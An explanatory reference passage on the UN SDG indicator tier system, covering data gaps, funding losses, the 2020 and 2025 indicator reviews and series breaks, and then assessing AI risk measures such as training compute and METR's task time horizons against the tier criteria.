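The Tier I definition requires countries to produce data "regularly", but it sets no maximum age for a figure and no minimum number of surveys per decade. Global Policy Forum (2018) cited a UN Women report which found that many of the gender indicators relied on ad hoc or one-off data collection outside national statistical plans. A one-off survey funded by a donor can give a country a figure, but it is weak evidence that the country will produce another.

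The tiers do not show an indicator's validity, meaning whether it measures what its target is about. The group considers validity separately, in reviews that can replace an indicator that does not fit its target well. An indicator can have a clear concept, an agreed method and data from every country, and still describe only a convenient part of the target. For example, renewable capacity in watts per person is easy to define and to collect data on, but that does not make it a good measure of support for research.

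The IAEG-SDGs introduced the tiers to plan work on the indicators, so none of this is a failure by its own standard. Problems arise when other people read the tiers as grades for quality. The names encourage this reading, since most readers will assume that Tier I is better than Tier II.

### Is tiering politics by other means?

Sociologists who study how international organisations produce statistics object more fundamentally that the IAEG-SDGs makes political choices while presenting itself as a neutral technical body. Governments and donors pay attention to issues that have an indicator in the framework, so deciding which indicators are mature enough also influences which problems the world works on. Meeting the criteria also takes money, so an agency that can pay for years of consultations and pilots has a better chance of making its definition of a problem the official one.

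The migration indicator, for example, has a target of safe and orderly migration, and its custodians measure it by asking governments about their own policies. They chose this method for practical reasons, since the survey already existed and governments were used to answering it, but the official measure includes nothing from migrants themselves. The group approved the method based on its consultations and pilot, and the four criteria did not require the group to consider whether governments were the right people to judge.

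In 2020 the group proposed deleting five indicators, including 8.9.2, on jobs in sustainable tourism. Some Caribbean countries, which earn a large part of their income from tourism, fought this deletion at the Statistical Commission. IISD's *UN Statistical Commission Adopts 36 Changes to SDG Indicators* (2020) reports that the director of the UN Statistics Division called the changes a "package deal" and warned against reopening one of them. Suriname asked for the record to show that part of the Commission did not accept the decision. The Commission deleted the indicator, but noted the concerns and asked for more work on the subject. The target's remaining indicator was tourism's contribution to GDP, which does not measure sustainability.

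That outcome is hard to describe as purely technical. The lack of an agreed method was a real problem, but the decision to resolve it by a fixed date and protect the package from individual objections was diplomatic. The IAEG-SDGs partly accepts this in its own review, where it describes the work as both technical and political.

The IAEG-SDGs argues that the tiers worked because they let it adopt a broad framework on time, show openly which parts were unfinished and concentrate on those. Between 2017 and 2019 it changed the tier of almost 100 indicators. International standards normally take years to develop, and the group credits the urgency of the SDGs with faster agreement on subjects such as violence against children and cooperation between developing countries. Some statisticians add that an imperfect number is better than none, because without one people can use the same word for different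 things without noticing.

The speed is well documented, but it is less clear how much of it the tiers caused. Over the same period, the Commission was pressing for faster work, the 2020 review was approaching, and custodians knew they could lose indicators they had failed to develop. The tiers probably helped by making it obvious which indicators were at risk, but there is no comparable framework without tiers to test this against. The pressure for speed may also have encouraged the group to accept methods that needed more work.

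The critics have not shown that any particular promotion was wrong. Evidence from inside the system is more worrying. By 2019 a few countries were questioning methods that the group had already approved and asking it to look at them again. Gennari et al. report that the group "discreetly distanced itself" from these requests while the Commission pushed it to clear Tier III. Indicators that lost their data could drop from Tier I to Tier II, which happened six times in three years. The group had no equally routine way to return an indicator to Tier III when its method came into doubt.

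## Why do data gaps persist after a method is agreed?

Once Tier III was empty, every SDG indicator had a method that countries could use, and the supply of data grew. The global SDG database held about 330,000 records on 115 indicators in 2016. It held more than 3 million by 2025 and covered 233 indicators by 2026, according to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). IISD reports that the total was still about 1.4 million in 2020, so most of the growth came after the IAEG-SDGs had approved the last methods.

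Over the decade, the share of indicators with good coverage rose from about a third to almost 70 per cent. Those figures are close to the shares in Tier I in 2016 and 2026, so "good coverage" probably means meeting the Tier I rule.

The number of records can rise tenfold without a tenfold rise in the number of countries reporting, because each record is a single value. A country that breaks one statistic down by sex and age adds several records for the same year, and modelled estimates also count as records.

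### Why coverage figures disagree

The UN compares the Goals by trend coverage, the proportion of countries with at least two data points since 2015. In 2025, trend coverage was above 80 per cent for Goal 7 (energy) but below 30 per cent for Goals 5 (gender equality), 11 (cities), 13 (climate action) and 16 (peace and justice), according to the United Nations' *Funding data and statistics* (2025).

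A year later, the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) recorded better data for every Goal since 2019 but still listed the same four as lagging. The 2026 SDG report finds that fewer than a third of the indicators in these areas have sufficient trend data. This figure counts indicators, while the 2025 figure of "below 30 per cent" counts countries, so comparing them doesn't show whether the data improved or worsened.

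Other published figures count other things again:

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Indicators with any data in the global database, 2026 | 233 of 234 |
| Targets that the UN could assess with trend data, 2026 | 139 of 169 |
| Indicators with good coverage, 2026 | almost 70% |
| Indicators with sufficient country-level data, 2023 | about 55% |
| Goal 5 data, at least one data point from any year, 2025 | 57.4% |
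| Goal 5 data, at least two data points since 2015, 2025 | below 30% |

Different coverage figures for the same indicator can all be correct. Suppose that, in a world of 200 countries, 150 have run the survey needed for an invented indicator, 120 have run it since 2015, and 50 have run it twice since 2015. The indicator's coverage is 75 per cent if any data point counts, 60 per cent if only data since 2015 count, and 25 per cent if a country needs two data points since 2015 to show a trend. The indicator might still be in Tier I, provided the 120 countries are spread evenly across the regions.

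The last row of the table is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether gender equality is improving. The two Goal 5 figures suggest that roughly half or more of the country data on the subject consists of old figures or single observations.

Global figures can hide these gaps. The UN estimates that two in three children worldwide regularly endure violent punishment at home, but it has data from only about 90 countries, mostly low- and middle-income ones. Its estimate that a median of 17 per cent of people paid or were asked for a bribe in the past year combines surveys from 139 countries, done at different times between 2015 and 2024. The United Nations' *Note to the reader* (2026) acknowledges that regional aggregates obscure the lack of adequate data in many parts of the world.

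### Why countries do not report

An agreed method is of little use to a country that lacks the data to apply it. Between 2015 and 2024, 31 countries did not hold a population census because of the COVID-19 pandemic, lack of money or political instability. Statisticians use a census to calculate rates per head and to draw the samples for household surveys. If a country last counted its people in 2008, a survey in 2024 may miss whole neighbourhoods built since then, even if the interviewers follow the metadata exactly.

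Data on ocean acidity are missing where countries lack monitoring stations. The number of stations rose from 178 in 2021 to 906 in 2026, but the UN still calls the monitoring patchy.

Data gaps on politically sensitive subjects are harder to fix with money. The IAEG-SDGs credits the SDGs with giving countries legitimacy and political cover to measure corruption, bribery and illicit financial flows. A statistical office that wants to ask people about bribes can now point to a global indicator its own government accepted, which probably helps explain the 139 countries with data. Progress has been slower on inequality and subsidies, where the group reports that some data production may be deliberately constrained to manage public narratives.

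This complicates the group's advice that countries should fill the gaps that matter most for policy and that people should not treat incomplete coverage as failure. The advice is sensible for an office with few staff, but a government could follow it and leave out the subjects on which it performs badly. The group recognises this risk and calls for safeguards.

Other indicators need a new survey, or new questions in an existing one. Indicator 16.6.2 is the proportion of people satisfied with their last experience of public services. Ministries don't hold this information, so someone has to survey a sample of the population and repeat the survey a few years later. The trend data the UN published in 2026 cover 95 countries and concern satisfaction with the availability of healthcare, which is a related but different question.

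Surveys were the source for 80 of the 232 SDG indicators in 2021, according to the Inter-Secretariat Working Group on Household Surveys' *Positioning Household Surveys for the Next Decade* (2021).

Gaps also arise when an indicator has many parts and a country has data for only some of them. One of the poverty indicators measures how much public spending on education, health and cash transfers reaches the poorest fifth of the population. In 2026, 132 countries had comparable data for at least one of the three sectors, but only 54 had data for all three. Missing parts also distort comparisons. On average the poorest fifth receives 32 per cent of spending on transfers but only 18 per cent of spending on health, so a country that reported only transfers would look much more generous to the poor than one that reported only health.

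The more parts an indicator has, the less likely a country is to have data for all of them. If a country has a four in five chance of having each part, and the chances are independent, it would have all the parts of a three-part indicator about half the time, and all 11 parts of the sustainable agriculture indicator about 9 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because one good farm survey can supply most of the 11, but then the indicator depends on that survey.

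### Data by disability and other characteristics

The SDG framework asks countries to break indicators down, where relevant, by income, sex, age, race, ethnicity, migratory status, disability and geographic location, because averages can hide who is being left behind. Data by disability are especially sparse. There is still no international standard for identifying some groups in statistics, including undocumented migrants and national minorities.

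Sample size explains much of the difficulty. Suppose a survey interviews 10,000 adults, of whom 1,000 have a disability. Splitting those 1,000 by sex and by town or countryside leaves about 250 in each group, and splitting again into five income groups leaves about 50. For a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about one percentage point for the national figure and about 14 points for each group of 50. The country could therefore publish almost nothing about poor rural women with disabilities, even though its national figure would be reliable.

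A larger sample would solve this but would cost more. The IAEG-SDGs settled for a minimum set of breakdowns, taken from the wording of the targets, and left the final decision to countries.

### What monitoring costs

A 2015 estimate put the cost of monitoring the SDGs at $1 billion a year, and a 2016 estimate put it at $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year for 144 low- and middle-income countries. The 2016 estimate covered only Tier I and Tier II indicators. More than a third of the framework was in Tier III at the time, so the estimate left out the indicators that were going to need the most new work. The IAEG-SDGs admits that these estimates did not necessarily influence its choice of indicators.

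Countries and custodian agencies expected more funding for measurement after 2015, but the group concludes that most of it did not arrive. International support for statistics in developing countries did rise by 57 per cent between 2015 and 2023, to $1.14 billion. But this money pays for statistics of every kind, including censuses that countries would have needed without the SDGs, and it is only about two-fifths of the lower 2016 estimate. National budgets have to cover the rest, and many statistical offices have had flat or shrinking budgets while their work has grown.

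The funding figures themselves can change substantially with the method. Under an older method, support rose from $586 million in 2015 to $875 million in 2022. In 2025, PARIS21, a partnership that tracks this funding, began using large language models to identify statistical projects in aid records. Under the new method, support rose 8 per cent from 2022 to 2023, which implies about $1.06 billion for 2022, a fifth more than in the older series. Joining the two series would produce a jump in 2023 that is probably due mostly to the new method.

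The money also comes from few funders. In 2022 nine of them provided about 70 per cent, with the World Bank contributing 26 per cent and the United States 14 per cent. Low-income countries depend on such funders for more than 90 per cent of their planned household surveys, compared with around 20 per cent for middle- and high-income countries.

Aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. That year, 80 of the 135 countries implementing a national statistical plan had full funding for it, down from 95 of 137 the year before. In a UN survey sent to 130 statistical offices, 45 of the 68 that replied had lost funding since January 2025 (Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*, 2025). Offices that had lost funding may have been more likely to reply, and the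 task force warns that the results are only indicative.

### The loss of US funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are standardised household surveys on births, deaths, health and family life in low- and middle-income countries. From 1984, the US Agency for International Development paid for technical assistance to more than 400 of these surveys in over 90 countries, according to *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys*, a meeting report by the US population research organisation PRB. The US government terminated the programme on 24 February 2025.

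The cancelled Demographic and Health Surveys contract was worth $236.8 million for 2024 to 2029, and its end halted more than two dozen active surveys, the news outlet Devex reported in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (2026). Surveys in Indonesia, Malawi, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were nearly complete, according to *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey Program* from the US think tank Brookings. New researchers could not apply for access even to old data until registration reopened, according to King's *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*.

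The UN asked custodian agencies how much they relied on the programme, and they identified 39 indicators, one in six, with at least one data point from it since 2015. Eleven belong to Goal 3 (health) and six to Goal 5 (gender equality). The programme's surveys supplied 70 per cent of the data points for each of two indicators, women's decisions about contraception and reproductive health and sexual violence experienced in youth. They supplied more than half of those on female genital mutilation, slums and access to basic services.

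Other statistics depend on the surveys indirectly. The UN Population Division uses them to estimate births and deaths, and the maternal mortality estimates use the Division's figures. For the least developed countries, the surveys provided 57 per cent of the Division's data on deaths of children under five and 48 per cent of its data on adult deaths, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). For some countries, the surveys provided 80 to 90 per cent of its input data.

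The damage from a lost survey takes time to appear in coverage figures. If a country held its last survey in 2018 and lost the one due in 2025, its 2018 figure stays in the database, so the country still counts as having data and the total number of records does not fall. But with only one data point since 2015, it fails the test for trend coverage. The indicators' methods are as sound as before, and an indicator would lose its Tier I status only if enough countries dropped out for a region to fall below the threshold.

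The Gates Foundation gave a three-year grant of $39 million in July 2025, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The total is less than a fifth of the cancelled contract, though countries and other donors also pay for individual surveys. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and the programme had released six new datasets in six months. The DHS Program says the interim funding covers only selected services. The parts that the Gates grant does not yet cover include health facility assessments and questionnaire updates.

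The Gates grant ends in 2028, and the foundation has had limited success in attracting other donors. A UN task force plans to propose a long-term solution to the Statistical Commission in March 2027. One difficulty is that if each country pays for and controls its own survey, it may change the questions to suit its own needs, and the results may no longer be comparable.

An AI risk indicator that depended on one funder's testing programme would be vulnerable in the same way. Its method could remain valid, and its tier unchanged, for some time after the testing stopped.

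### Targets without a number

Even complete data would not show whether the world had met most of the SDG targets, because only about 30 per cent of them (roughly 51 of 169) state a number to reach. In 2026 the UN assessed 139 targets and judged 36 per cent of them to be on track or making moderate progress, but at least about 88 of the assessed targets had no number of their own.

For those targets, somebody has to decide how much progress is enough. There is no common method for deciding this, and the IAEG-SDGs notes that international bodies can reach different assessments of progress.

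Target 16.1 is to "significantly reduce" all forms of violence and related death rates. The data on homicide are fairly good. The global rate fell from 5.9 victims per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024, and if the trend continues it will be 25 per cent lower in 2030 than in 2015. The UN concludes that the world will miss the target because it takes "significantly" to mean by half. If it had chosen a fifth, the same data would show the world on course to meet the target.

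## How have indicators been revised, and what did revision cost?

The IAEG-SDGs can propose changing an indicator if almost no country can collect the data it requires, or if it has plenty of data but measures the wrong thing. It proposes small refinements each year, and it carried out comprehensive reviews in 2020 and 2025. The 2025 review was the last, so only refinements are possible until the SDG period ends in 2030.

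### Annual refinements

The United Nations' *Statistical Annex I and II* (2026) lists refinements for every year from 2018 to 2026. Some only correct a name. Indicator 17.4.1 was called debt service as a proportion of exports of goods and services until 2025, when the group added "primary income" to the name. The denominator had always included primary income, such as earnings from investments abroad, in a series that goes back to the 1970s, so no figure changed. But anyone who had taken the old name literally would have misunderstood the ratio.

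Other refinements change what an indicator means. Until 2020, indicator 14.2.1 was the proportion of countries' exclusive economic zones (the waters whose resources a coastal state controls) managed with ecosystem-based approaches. A refinement changed it to the number of countries using such approaches. If ten countries with zones of equal size each managed a tenth of their waters this way, the old indicator would be 10 per cent, while the new one would be ten countries out of ten.

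The 2020 review counted a change to one of the 11 sub-indicators for sustainable agriculture as a major change. In 2024 the UN Environment Programme withdrew a proposal on biodiversity targets from the 2025 review, and the group handled it as a refinement. Whether a change is "minor" therefore depends partly on the procedure, so users have to check for themselves whether the figures are still comparable.

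### The 2020 review

The group opened a three-week call for proposals in late May 2019. It received 251 proposals from governments, international organisations, civil society, universities and companies. On a first check, about 100 met the criteria and another 35 were small enough to treat as refinements. The group put 53 proposals to a five-week public consultation that began in early August, also considered seven late ones, and settled its list by December.

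A proposal needed an agreed method and available data, and the framework was to stay about the same size. The group could replace or revise an indicator that fitted its target badly, and could delete a Tier III indicator whose development had stalled. It would add an indicator only in exceptional cases, for example if no existing indicator covered a crucial part of a target.

The table compares the outcome with that of the 2025 review, using figures from the IAEG-SDGs.

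| | 2020 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 251 | 68 |
| Proposals in the public consultation | 53 | 15 |
| Indicators replaced | 14 | 2 |
| Indicators revised | 8 | 6 |
| Indicators added | 8 | 3 |
| Indicators deleted | 6, one only in part | 0 |
| Total before and after | 232 and 231 | 231 and 234 |

The 2020 total fell by one even though additions outnumbered deletions, because several replacements repeat an indicator from another target and the UN counts a repeated indicator only once.

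Some of the additions filled obvious gaps. Until this review, Goal 13, on climate action, had no indicator for total annual greenhouse gas emissions. IISD reports that China voiced concern about the new indicator, arguing that the response to climate change should preserve each country's equal right to development. The review also added indicators for the number of migrants who die trying to cross borders and the proportion of people who are refugees.

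The replacements were more mixed. Indicator 13.3.1 had counted countries that taught about climate change at every level of education. The group replaced it with a broader indicator on education for sustainable development, which was already in use under Goals 4 and 12. In the same round, it cut the words "including climate change education" from the Goal 12 version. Five years later, it revised the method to add a "greening" component for climate education.

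The deletions left a trap for anyone who works with the data:

| Deleted in 2020 | What it measured | What the number means now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.a.1 | Share of a government's own resources spent on poverty reduction programmes | Aid grants for poverty reduction, as a share of the recipient's national income |
| 4.2.1, in part | Development of children under two | The same indicator for older children under five |
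| 8.9.2 | Share of tourism jobs that are in sustainable tourism | People employed in tourism |
| 11.c.1 | Share of support to the poorest countries spent on buildings made with local materials | Aid and other official finance for urban infrastructure |
| 13.3.2 | Countries reporting stronger capacity to adapt to climate change and cut emissions | Not reused |
| 17.6.1 | Science and technology cooperation agreements | The indicator previously numbered 17.6.2 |

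Indicator 1.a.3 also disappeared from the list, but the group classed it as replaced, and its replacement took the number 1.a.1. The group deleted five indicators entirely, and four of their numbers now refer to different indicators. A researcher who merges old and new downloads by indicator number could put a percentage of tourism jobs and a count of tourism workers in the same column.

The changes also made work for countries. The Commission approved them in March 2020, and the UK finished updating its national SDG data platform in April 2021, according to *2020 indicator changes* (2021), a notice on the site. The platform archived the indicators that the review had revised or deleted. Every country with a similar platform had to make the same updates during the pandemic.

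### Buildings made with local materials

Target 11.c is to support the least developed countries in building sustainable and resilient buildings from local materials. Its only indicator, 11.c.1, was the proportion of financial support to those countries that went to constructing and retrofitting "sustainable, resilient and resource-efficient buildings utilizing local materials". The custodian was UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities and housing.

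The description of indicator 11.c.1 was unstable from the start. UN-Habitat's *Metadata on SDGs Indicator 11.c.1* (2018) described its aim as measuring the growing use and manufacture of local building materials. That is a different quantity from a share of financial support, because a country could use far more local brick without any foreign money.

In its mid-2018 work plan, UN-Habitat reported that it had finished the method in November 2017, after three global and three regional rounds of consultation, and was running pilots in countries including Kenya, Rwanda, Niger and Liberia. Calculating the indicator required combining two or three sources covering finance, construction and employment, and UN-Habitat acknowledged that not every country had comparable databases. The IAEG-SDGs did not accept that the method was ready. The indicator was still in Tier III at the end of 2019, when the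 group classed its development as stalled.

The most likely explanation is that nobody records the money in a way that fits the definition. Suppose a country receives $500 million in support, and $50 million of it pays for schools and clinics. If $10 million of that went to buildings that met every condition, the indicator would be 2 per cent. To find the $10 million, someone would have to read the project documents and judge each building, including whether cement counts as local if a nearby factory makes it from imported ingredients.

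Ndugwa (2023), UN-Habitat's data chief, later described the problem with the financial records in *SDG Target 11c*, a presentation to the IAEG-SDGs, explaining that there was no direct aid for producing local building materials. Most of the money for construction arrived indirectly, through sectors such as education, health and industry. A donor that pays for a school is likely to record it as education spending, regardless of the materials used to build it.

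In its criteria, the group promised a replacement whenever it deleted a target's only indicator. It repeatedly consulted UN agencies and regional organisations about target 11.c but found no suitable replacement. It deleted the indicator anyway, encouraged countries to monitor the target in whatever way they could, and hoped for a new proposal in 2025. The target then had no global indicator for five years, a third of the SDG period.

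Ndugwa proposed using aid for infrastructure, on which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already published data for 82 countries. In 2025 the Commission adopted a version that measures official development assistance and other official flows in support of urban infrastructure. It has a workable method because it leaves out the difficult parts of the target. Its name does not mention local materials, sustainability or the least developed countries, so a loan for a city water main made of imported pipe would presumably raise the figure. The UN database still had no data for the indicator in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal* (2025), though the group expected some by December.

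UN-Habitat's work on the first method produced no global series. The new indicator at least gives the target a number, but that number does not show whether the poorest countries are getting help to build with local materials.

### The 2025 review

Preparations for the second review began in November 2022, when the IAEG-SDGs agreed on its principles. The Commission adopted the detailed criteria in early 2024, and the call for proposals ran through April of that year. The rules were stricter than in 2020:

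- The number of indicators should stay the same, so as not to add to the work of national statistical offices.
- The group would not consider Tier III proposals. A proposed indicator needed an agreed method and data for at least 40 per cent of countries and of the population across the regions where it was relevant.
- The group would consider an addition only in exceptional cases, to cover a crucial part of a target or a critical new issue.
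- It could delete a Tier II indicator that had never produced any data or had proved too difficult for countries. If that was the target's only indicator, it would propose a replacement.

Of the 68 proposals, 42 were for revisions, 23 for additions, three for replacements and none for deletions. The group chose 15 for a public consultation in July and August 2024, which drew more than 700 responses. It passed another 18 to the custodian agencies to handle as refinements or changes to the metadata.

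According to the IAEG-SDGs' *2025 Comprehensive Review Process and result* (2025), the 15 proposals fell to 14 after the withdrawal and then to a final 11. A comparison of the consultation list with the final list shows that only eight of the 11 had been in the consultation. The other three were the new 11.c.1, a change to the indicator on livestock breeds at risk of extinction, and the climate education component. The group did not explain in its report to the Commission how these three got onto the list. They may well have come from the proposals it was handling separately, or from UN-Habitat, which had planned to finish its first data tables in June 2024, two months after the call closed.

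The UN Statistical Commission could have amended the group's list of changes, but in March 2025 it adopted the list as presented: two replacements, six revisions, three additions and no deletions (decision 56/105, *Report on the fifty-sixth session*, 2025).

The framework therefore grew by three indicators, despite the aim of no growth. Two of them, the new 11.c.1 and the new 8.9.2, filled gaps left by the 2020 deletions. The new 8.9.2 covers people employed in tourism. It followed the Caribbean countries' objections in 2020 and two years' work by a task team of 13 countries and five organisations. The third addition was the proportion of young children and women with a minimally diverse diet, for target 2.2 on malnutrition.

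The group also reviewed indicators with poor data. Two had no data, and 32 had data from fewer than 30 per cent of countries. The rules allowed the group to delete at least some of these, but it kept all 34. Custodians had promised data for the two that had none. For one of them, indicator 5.2.2 on sexual violence by people other than partners, they expected figures for 123 countries by September 2025. By that October, the expected date was December.

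### How a new definition changes a trend

One problem with revising an indicator is that it can interrupt a trend, which is meaningful only if the same thing is measured throughout. Indicator 8.3.1 used to be the share of workers outside agriculture who had informal jobs, roughly those without legal or social protection. The 2020 review extended it to all workers. The figures below are for an invented country with ten million workers.

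| | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Farm workers | 4 million | 3 million |
| Informal farm workers | 3.6 million | 2.7 million |
| Other workers | 6 million | 7 million |
| Informal workers outside farming | 2.4 million | 2.94 million |
| Old definition | 40% | 42% |
| New definition | 60% | 56.4% |

Informal work has increased under the old definition but fallen under the new one, because people have left farming, where nearly all the jobs were informal. Both results are correct. But if the country published 40 per cent in the first year and 56.4 per cent after the change, comparing the two figures would suggest that informal work had risen by about 16 points, which is wrong under either definition.

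A break in a data series can also leave no visible jump. Indicator 3.8.2 is the proportion of people in households that spend a lot on health. Until 2025 it compared health spending with the household's total spending or income. The revised indicator counts people in households whose health spending exceeds 40 per cent of their discretionary budget, which is roughly what they have left after basic needs.

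A poor household might spend 1,000 a month, including 800 on basic needs and 90 on health. Health takes 9 per cent of its total spending but 45 per cent of its discretionary budget, which is what remains after basic needs. A rich household might spend 10,000, including 2,000 on basic needs and 1,500 on health, so health takes 15 per cent of its total spending and about 19 per cent of its discretionary budget. The old indicator, with a threshold of 10 per cent of total spending, would have counted the rich household and missed the poor one, and the new version does the reverse. In a country with equal numbers of each, the national figure would stay the same even though the households counted were entirely different. The new definition is clearly better for finding people whom medical bills push into hardship, so keeping the old one for comparability would have meant continuing to miss some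 of them.

The usual remedy is to recalculate earlier figures. The agencies that estimate maternal mortality do this every round, back to 2000. A statistical office can do it for informal work if its earlier surveys included farmers and it still has the individual answers. If those surveys covered only towns, it has to begin a new series under the new definition. A country with surveys in 2017 and 2022 would then go from two usable data points to none, and would drop out of the UN's count of countries with trend data.

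Real breaks in a data series can be large. PARIS21's new method, for example, raised its estimate of funding for statistics in 2022 by about a fifth. Frequent changes make such breaks harder to manage. Four of the six indicators revised in 2025 had also been replaced, revised or reworded in 2020. Before the end of 2025, the group proposed further refinements to indicator 3.8.2, which it had just revised, and to the diet indicator, which it had just added.

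### Stability or relevance

The case for the strict rules of 2025 is that most countries had already built their reporting around the framework, and a new indicator might produce only one or two data points before 2030, too few to show much of a trend. Some governments had made a similar argument in 2020, when the United Arab Emirates suggested cancelling every indicator still in Tier III because so little time remained to implement them.

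The rules were much stricter for new indicators than for existing ones. A proposed indicator needed data for 40 per cent of countries, but 32 existing indicators stayed in the framework with data for less than 30 per cent. Keeping them protects the money and work that countries and agencies have put into them, but some of it may be wasted anyway. The IAEG-SDGs accepted that if reporting has not improved by 2030, these indicators may be too complex and costly, or not a priority for countries.

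The exception for critical new issues was also narrower than it looks, because a new issue will rarely have an agreed method and data from 40 per cent of countries, so it would usually fail the second rule before anyone considered the exception. Proposals on breastfeeding and homelessness, both older concerns, reached the consultation but failed, although the breastfeeding proposal drew 212 responses, the second-highest number. The group has stressed that leaving an indicator out does not mean the issue is less important.

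If applied to AI, the 40 per cent rule would exclude almost any indicator of what frontier models can do, because most countries cannot test those models. This is an inference from the rule, which the group wrote for national statistics. The designers of an AI scheme could count developers or models instead of countries, but they would still have to decide how much data to require before admitting a measure of a newly discovered risk.

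Civil-society critics doubt that revising individual indicators is enough. Social Watch's *Global Indicator Framework for SDGs* credits the 2020 review with adding some indicators that campaigners had long wanted. It also raises the question of whether other assessments have overtaken the framework. Those assessments examine things that the framework omits and that refining any single indicator would not address, such as global constraints on poor countries and cases where progress on one goal sets back another.

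In their contribution to the IAEG-SDGs' review of the decade, the custodian agencies approve of combining annual refinements with a larger review every five years, but conclude that the reviews often produced little substantive change for the work involved. The numbers support this. There was one major change for every seven proposals in 2020 and one for every six in 2025, and the second review took more than two years from its principles to the final decision. The agencies recommend continuous refinement instead of rigid review cycles.

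When the IAEG-SDGs set up a working group on a broader measure of support to developing countries, it asked for a proposal by 2022 because it considered the subject too urgent to wait for the five-yearly review due in 2025.

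## Which AI risk indicators exist, and which tier would each fall in?

The UN chose its SDG indicators first and then had to find methods and data for many of them, whereas in AI the measures came first. Non-profit organisations, universities, companies and a few intergovernmental bodies have each built their own, and eight kinds are developed enough to assess against the SDG tier criteria. Two cover computing power, two cover what models can do, and the rest cover how models behave in tests, harm that has already happened, and how well developers and governments have prepared. Their producers do not use the SDG tiers, so the tiers assigned here are this reference's own judgement.

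### Computing power

Training compute is the total number of calculations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that specialised chips perform to train an AI model. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run can estimate it. For example, if 100,000 chips run for 30 days, and each could do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the total is about 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI uses calculations of this kind to estimate the training compute of models whose developers do not disclose it.

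Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that training compute for notable models doubles about every five months, or grows about fivefold a year, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). The newest figure comes from Anthropic, which stated in December 2026 that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many of them considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Another user replied that the statement covered only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so Anthropic's largest training run, which this indicator is supposed to track, could have used more.

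The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, so training compute is clear enough as a concept to use in law. Its link to risk is less certain, because the indicator could stay flat while the danger grew if developers can build very capable models with modest amounts of compute. backslashN drew a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips.

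Installed capacity is the computing power of all the AI chips in a country, whatever their owners use them for. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China and the remaining 18 per cent to all other countries. Since 2024, the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at the same rate, chips less than a year old would make up about 60 per cent of it, and figures published two years late would leave out 84 per cent of current capacity.

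A country's total also depends on how "installed" is defined. If a foreign cloud company owns all 100,000 AI chips in a country and rents nine-tenths of them to customers abroad, the country has 100,000 chips by location, none by ownership and 10,000 by domestic use. Epoch AI's import data are closest to the count by location. That count is reasonable for a government that wants to know where it could inspect or tax the hardware, but it shows little about who controls the chips.

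### How long a task can an AI agent complete?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps by themselves. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the length of each task. The agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

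Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and α and β are numbers estimated for each agent. Suppose an agent has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. Its chance is one half when log₂(t) is 7, so its time horizon is 128 minutes. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the same agent manages only tasks of about 26 minutes. A published horizon therefore means little without its success rate.

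A horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does an agent have an even chance of success on every task whose length matches its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

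In November 2026 METR published an update that included much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

Independent checks have mostly supported the trend but cast more doubt on the individual figures. METR's earlier set had 228 tasks, and for 29 per cent of them METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, included this uncertainty in the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by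 a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the current pace. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness. For AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as those that take them 30. Growth in the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The unit is easy to understand, but the same proportional increase doesn't represent the same amount of progress along the whole scale.

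The task set is also limited in that nearly all its tasks have answers a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of the update, that AI R&D abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff judged none of the results useful. On that task Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

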